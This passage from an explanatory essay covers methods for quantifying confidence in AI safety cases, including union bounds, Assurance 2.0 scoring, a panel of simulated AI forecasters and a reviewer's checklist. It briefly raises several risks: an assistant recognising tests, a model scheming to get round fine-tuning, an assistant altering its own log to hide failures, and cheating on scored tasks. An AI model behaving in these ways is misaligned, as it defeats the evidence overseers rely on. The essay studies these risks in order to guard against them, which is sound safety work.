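The figure for tuning comes from a 99% bound for the chosen version, which allows for the five versions tried. If engineers had instead fixed the assistant's mistakes on those 2,000 tasks, the sample could no longer be used to bound the failure rate on other tasks.

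Several small problems can together use up the margin. Suppose tasks cluster as in the table, reviewers miss a tenth of failures, and the assistant recognises a tenth of the reviewed tasks as tests. Any one of these alone would leave the bound below 1.7%, but all three together raise it to about 2.05%, so the claim fails.

The company's own conditions for withdrawing the claim also reduce the margin, because they allow up to 0.5% of tasks to be of an untested kind. If the assistant failed on all of those tasks, the bound would rise to 1.94%. If reviewers also missed one failure in 20, it would exceed 2%. Testing each assumption separately can miss this, so the company should also calculate the bound for the combination of problems it considers plausible.

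### How doubts add up

Another approach is to give each assumption a probability. Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of five assumptions, and its bound has a 5% chance of failing even if all five hold. The chance that at least one thing goes wrong is then at most

6 × 5% = 30%,

so the company can guarantee only 70%. This is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. It holds however the events are related. If all six were independent, the overall figure would be 0.95^6, or about 74%. To guarantee 95% overall, the company would need about 99.2% for each of the six.

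The calculation mixes two kinds of probability. The 5% for the bound is how often the method would fail if the company repeated the sampling many times, while the 95% for an assumption is how strongly somebody believes it. That belief isn't a frequency, because the reviewers' labels are either good enough or they aren't, however many samples the company draws.

The two can be combined before the company draws its sample. At that point, someone who accepts all five credences should put the chance that the bound will be below the true failure rate at 30% or less. After the result is in, the 70% is not the probability that the claim is true, because that also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was beforehand, as with the 100 candidate systems in the first section.

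The 70% is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if any false assumption would make the conclusion false. In the table, clustering raises the bound to only 1.7%, so the company can be wrong about independence and still meet its limit.

A practical solution is to keep the two kinds of probability separate. The company reports the 95% bound, lists the assumptions behind it, and shows what happens if they fail. Someone who wants a single probability can use a Bayesian method, but must justify a prior for every uncertain quantity, including the reviewers' errors and the difference between test and deployment.

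### Scoring a whole argument

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a confidence score for part of their cyber case using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Users of the method first build a logically valid argument with strong enough evidence, then search for defeaters. They record any remaining doubts and decide whether those doubts are acceptable. They calculate probabilities only after checking the logic.

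The method can combine probabilities by adding up the doubts, as in the union bound, or by multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent. Barrett and colleagues applied both to the seven-day shutdown claim, using invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for its three parts and further probabilities for the side-claims. Multiplying gave about 20% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts gave zero confidence, because they totaled more than 100%.

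Even this fragment has seven components that need a probability. For 95% confidence in the shutdown claim, each component would need a probability of about 99.3% by either method. They doubt that anyone could justify such high probabilities, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. If the stages aren't independent, multiplying can make a case look stronger or weaker than it is. Adding doubts still gives a valid upper limit, even if the same overworked team is responsible for every stage.

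A more serious weakness is that both methods give lower confidence when the same argument is stated in more detail. Suppose the company is 95% sure that its reviewers label tasks correctly. It then splits this claim into two, that the reviewers catch failures and that they don't raise false alarms, and is 95% sure of each. The guaranteed confidence falls to 90%, although only the wording has changed. Assurance 2.0 lets the assessor compensate by adjusting the score by hand, which makes it more subjective.

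### A panel of AI forecasters

To estimate the probabilities for the individual claims, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, prompted to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the estimates roughly agreed or after five rounds, whichever came first.

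The team then asked this panel to estimate the probability of eight possible defeaters in the cyber case. The panel gave a 67% chance to the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the one that a model would scheme to get round fine-tuning. The other six estimates were between 62% and 73%. When the team repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

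Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, even when assigned different roles, just as repeated verdicts from one AI judge tend to repeat its mistakes.

The team also tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. But a forecaster could be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, by giving every question the same average probability. Good calibration on public events is also weak evidence that the panel can judge a doubt about one company's safety procedures.

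Their advice on which defeaters to investigate first is more useful. They would start with those that are likely to be true, easy to check or likely to force a major redesign. For the coding assistant, checking whether some customers' tasks never reached the log might take an afternoon and could move the bound to 2.4%, so it makes sense to do that before a long study of whether the assistant recognises tests.

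They also want people outside the developer to look for defeaters, because a team writing a case for its own system has a motive to find it safe. They describe how outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

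### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of explicit probabilities argue that a decision-maker will ask how sure a safety case's authors are, and that "quite sure" is a poor answer. Numbers can help authors see which doubts matter most and when further work would add little. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to get, but think that trying to estimate them improves a safety case.

Many safety engineers are sceptical of quantifying confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods in 2017 and found that their supporters usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some gave implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive.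 The interviews are too few to show what the whole profession thinks, but they suggest that many of the people who would use these methods are unconvinced.

Numbers are a small part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, although they are sometimes grouped with the sceptics. They say that many quantitative methods "may struggle" with frontier AI, and their main example is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. They don't reject measured rates, and they cite the measured results of OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training as an example of an argument that a developer has reduced a risk.

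Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that their method differs because it scores only arguments that have already passed a check of their logic, and scores them conservatively. They also accept that the absolute scores mean little for a large case. They recommend using the scores to compare versions of an argument or to decide where to work next, and mainly for less critical systems. They thereby concede much of the criticism, since a company can't use a score that works only for comparisons to decide whether to release its assistant.

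The objections are much stronger against a confidence score for a whole argument than against a measured failure rate. The coding assistant's 1.45% comes from a sample that somebody else could draw again, but there is no sample to redraw for a judgement that an assumption is 95% likely. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend that anyone arguing for a probability should state it in the claim and justify it there, as the company does with its 2% limit. The company can use rougher judgements about the assumptions to decide what to investigate, without presenting them as part of the result.

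### A risk of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

Some numerical arguments leave out uncertainty. In an example from the guide to writing AI safety cases by Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, an organisation sets a limit of 0.25 on a system's risk score. Testing and field data give an estimated score of 0.18, so the organisation accepts the system.

The example doesn't say how much data produced the estimate. If the score is a failure rate, the answer depends on the sample size:

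| Result | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Below 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 failures in 50 cases** | 18% | 29% | No |
| **18 failures in 100 cases** | 18% | Just over 25% | No |
| **36 failures in 200 cases** | 18% | 23% | Yes |

These bounds account only for sampling error. The example leaves out labeling errors, differences between the test and field data, and any explanation of why 0.25 is tolerable. If the score combines several kinds of risk, its weights are uncertain too.

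Lee and colleagues meant their short example to illustrate a style of reasoning, and their fuller template for thresholds includes accounting for uncertainty and correlation. But someone who copied the short example would leave out that step, which is the most important part of the calculation.

Lee and colleagues' longer case study has a similar problem. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the human-AI pair was inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. They conclude that the new process is no worse and that its inconsistency is within a 5% tolerance. They mention confidence intervals but give only the point estimates.

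If the 2.8% is a share of the 200 bids, it is five or six bids. The exact 95% upper bound is then between 5.2% and 5.8%, above the tolerance. The two processes differ by less than one bid. Consistency is also a poor substitute for correctness, because two reviewers who make the same mistake will agree.

### What the coding-agent trial found missing

The RobotCorp trial of August 2026, also led by Stephen Barrett, shows what evidence a company lacks when it tries to write a safety case for a real model. The main gap, described in the first section, was that frontier developers don't give customers a safety case for the model itself. A customer can test the agent on its own code but can't easily find out how the developer trained the model or what the developer's safety tests missed.

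Barrett and colleagues also found that someone could attack the system that produces the evidence. For the coding assistant, that system includes the log, the judge and the store of human labels. An assistant that could change its own log could hide failures from the random sample, and this could not be detected with any formula. The company should therefore prevent the assistant from tampering with any part of this system, and include evidence in its safety case that it has done so.

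The trial also examined whether the people approving a system understand the case for it. A polished document is no longer proof that anyone understands the case, especially if an AI model helped write it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether their decision depends on it. An executive at the coding company should know that the 2% limit depends on customers catching nine defects in ten, but doesn't need to know how to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound.

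Independence between tasks is a useful simplification. It is rarely exactly true, but it may be close enough for a particular decision. One way to check is to calculate how much the bound changes without that assumption.

The evidence for this approach is still limited. RobotCorp is fictional, one author had developed the underlying method, and the team devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but didn't try them on anyone. The trial shows that people can follow the method and that doing so exposes gaps, but not that companies using it make better decisions.

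OpenAI's September 2026 call for safety documentation concerns an earlier decision, whether to continue a frontier training run. The coding assistant's failure rate couldn't support that decision, because the model keeps changing during training and might cause harm before there is a finished version to test. Starting this early would partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers leave their safety arguments until the end.

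### A reviewer's checklist

No study has counted how often each kind of fault overturns a safety case. Lee and colleagues at CSIRO found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring after release, but this figure doesn't measure how often the omission changes the conclusion. The order below is therefore a judgement, based mainly on the size of the errors in the experiments and examples described so far.

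1. Do the judge's error rates come from this version of the system, after any training or selection that used the judge? In Zhou's experiment, error rates measured before training would have understated the failure rate tenfold. A case that relies only on human labels can skip this question.
2. Would another reasonable definition of failure reverse the result? METR's estimate for one model varied more than twentyfold with the scoring of cheating.
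3. Which real tasks had no chance of selection, and has the mix of tasks changed? A change in the mix alone could double the coding assistant's failure rate.
4. Could the system tell that it was being tested? In the table of assumptions, this doubles the bound.
5. Did anyone use the evaluation data to improve the system or the judge? One judge agreed with people much less often on the full set of cases than on the examples used to tune it.
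6. What evidence supports the harm per failure? A small decline in customers' code review would halve the coding assistant's limit.
7. How many failures did the human reviewers miss, and did they work without seeing the judge's verdicts?
8. How many independent users or customers does the sample contain? In the running example, a few very heavy users could raise the bound to 2.1%.
9. Does the formula suit the number of failures? For the direct count, the choice between the exact method and the normal shortcut changes the bound by less than 0.1 points, although it can matter much more when failures are very rare.
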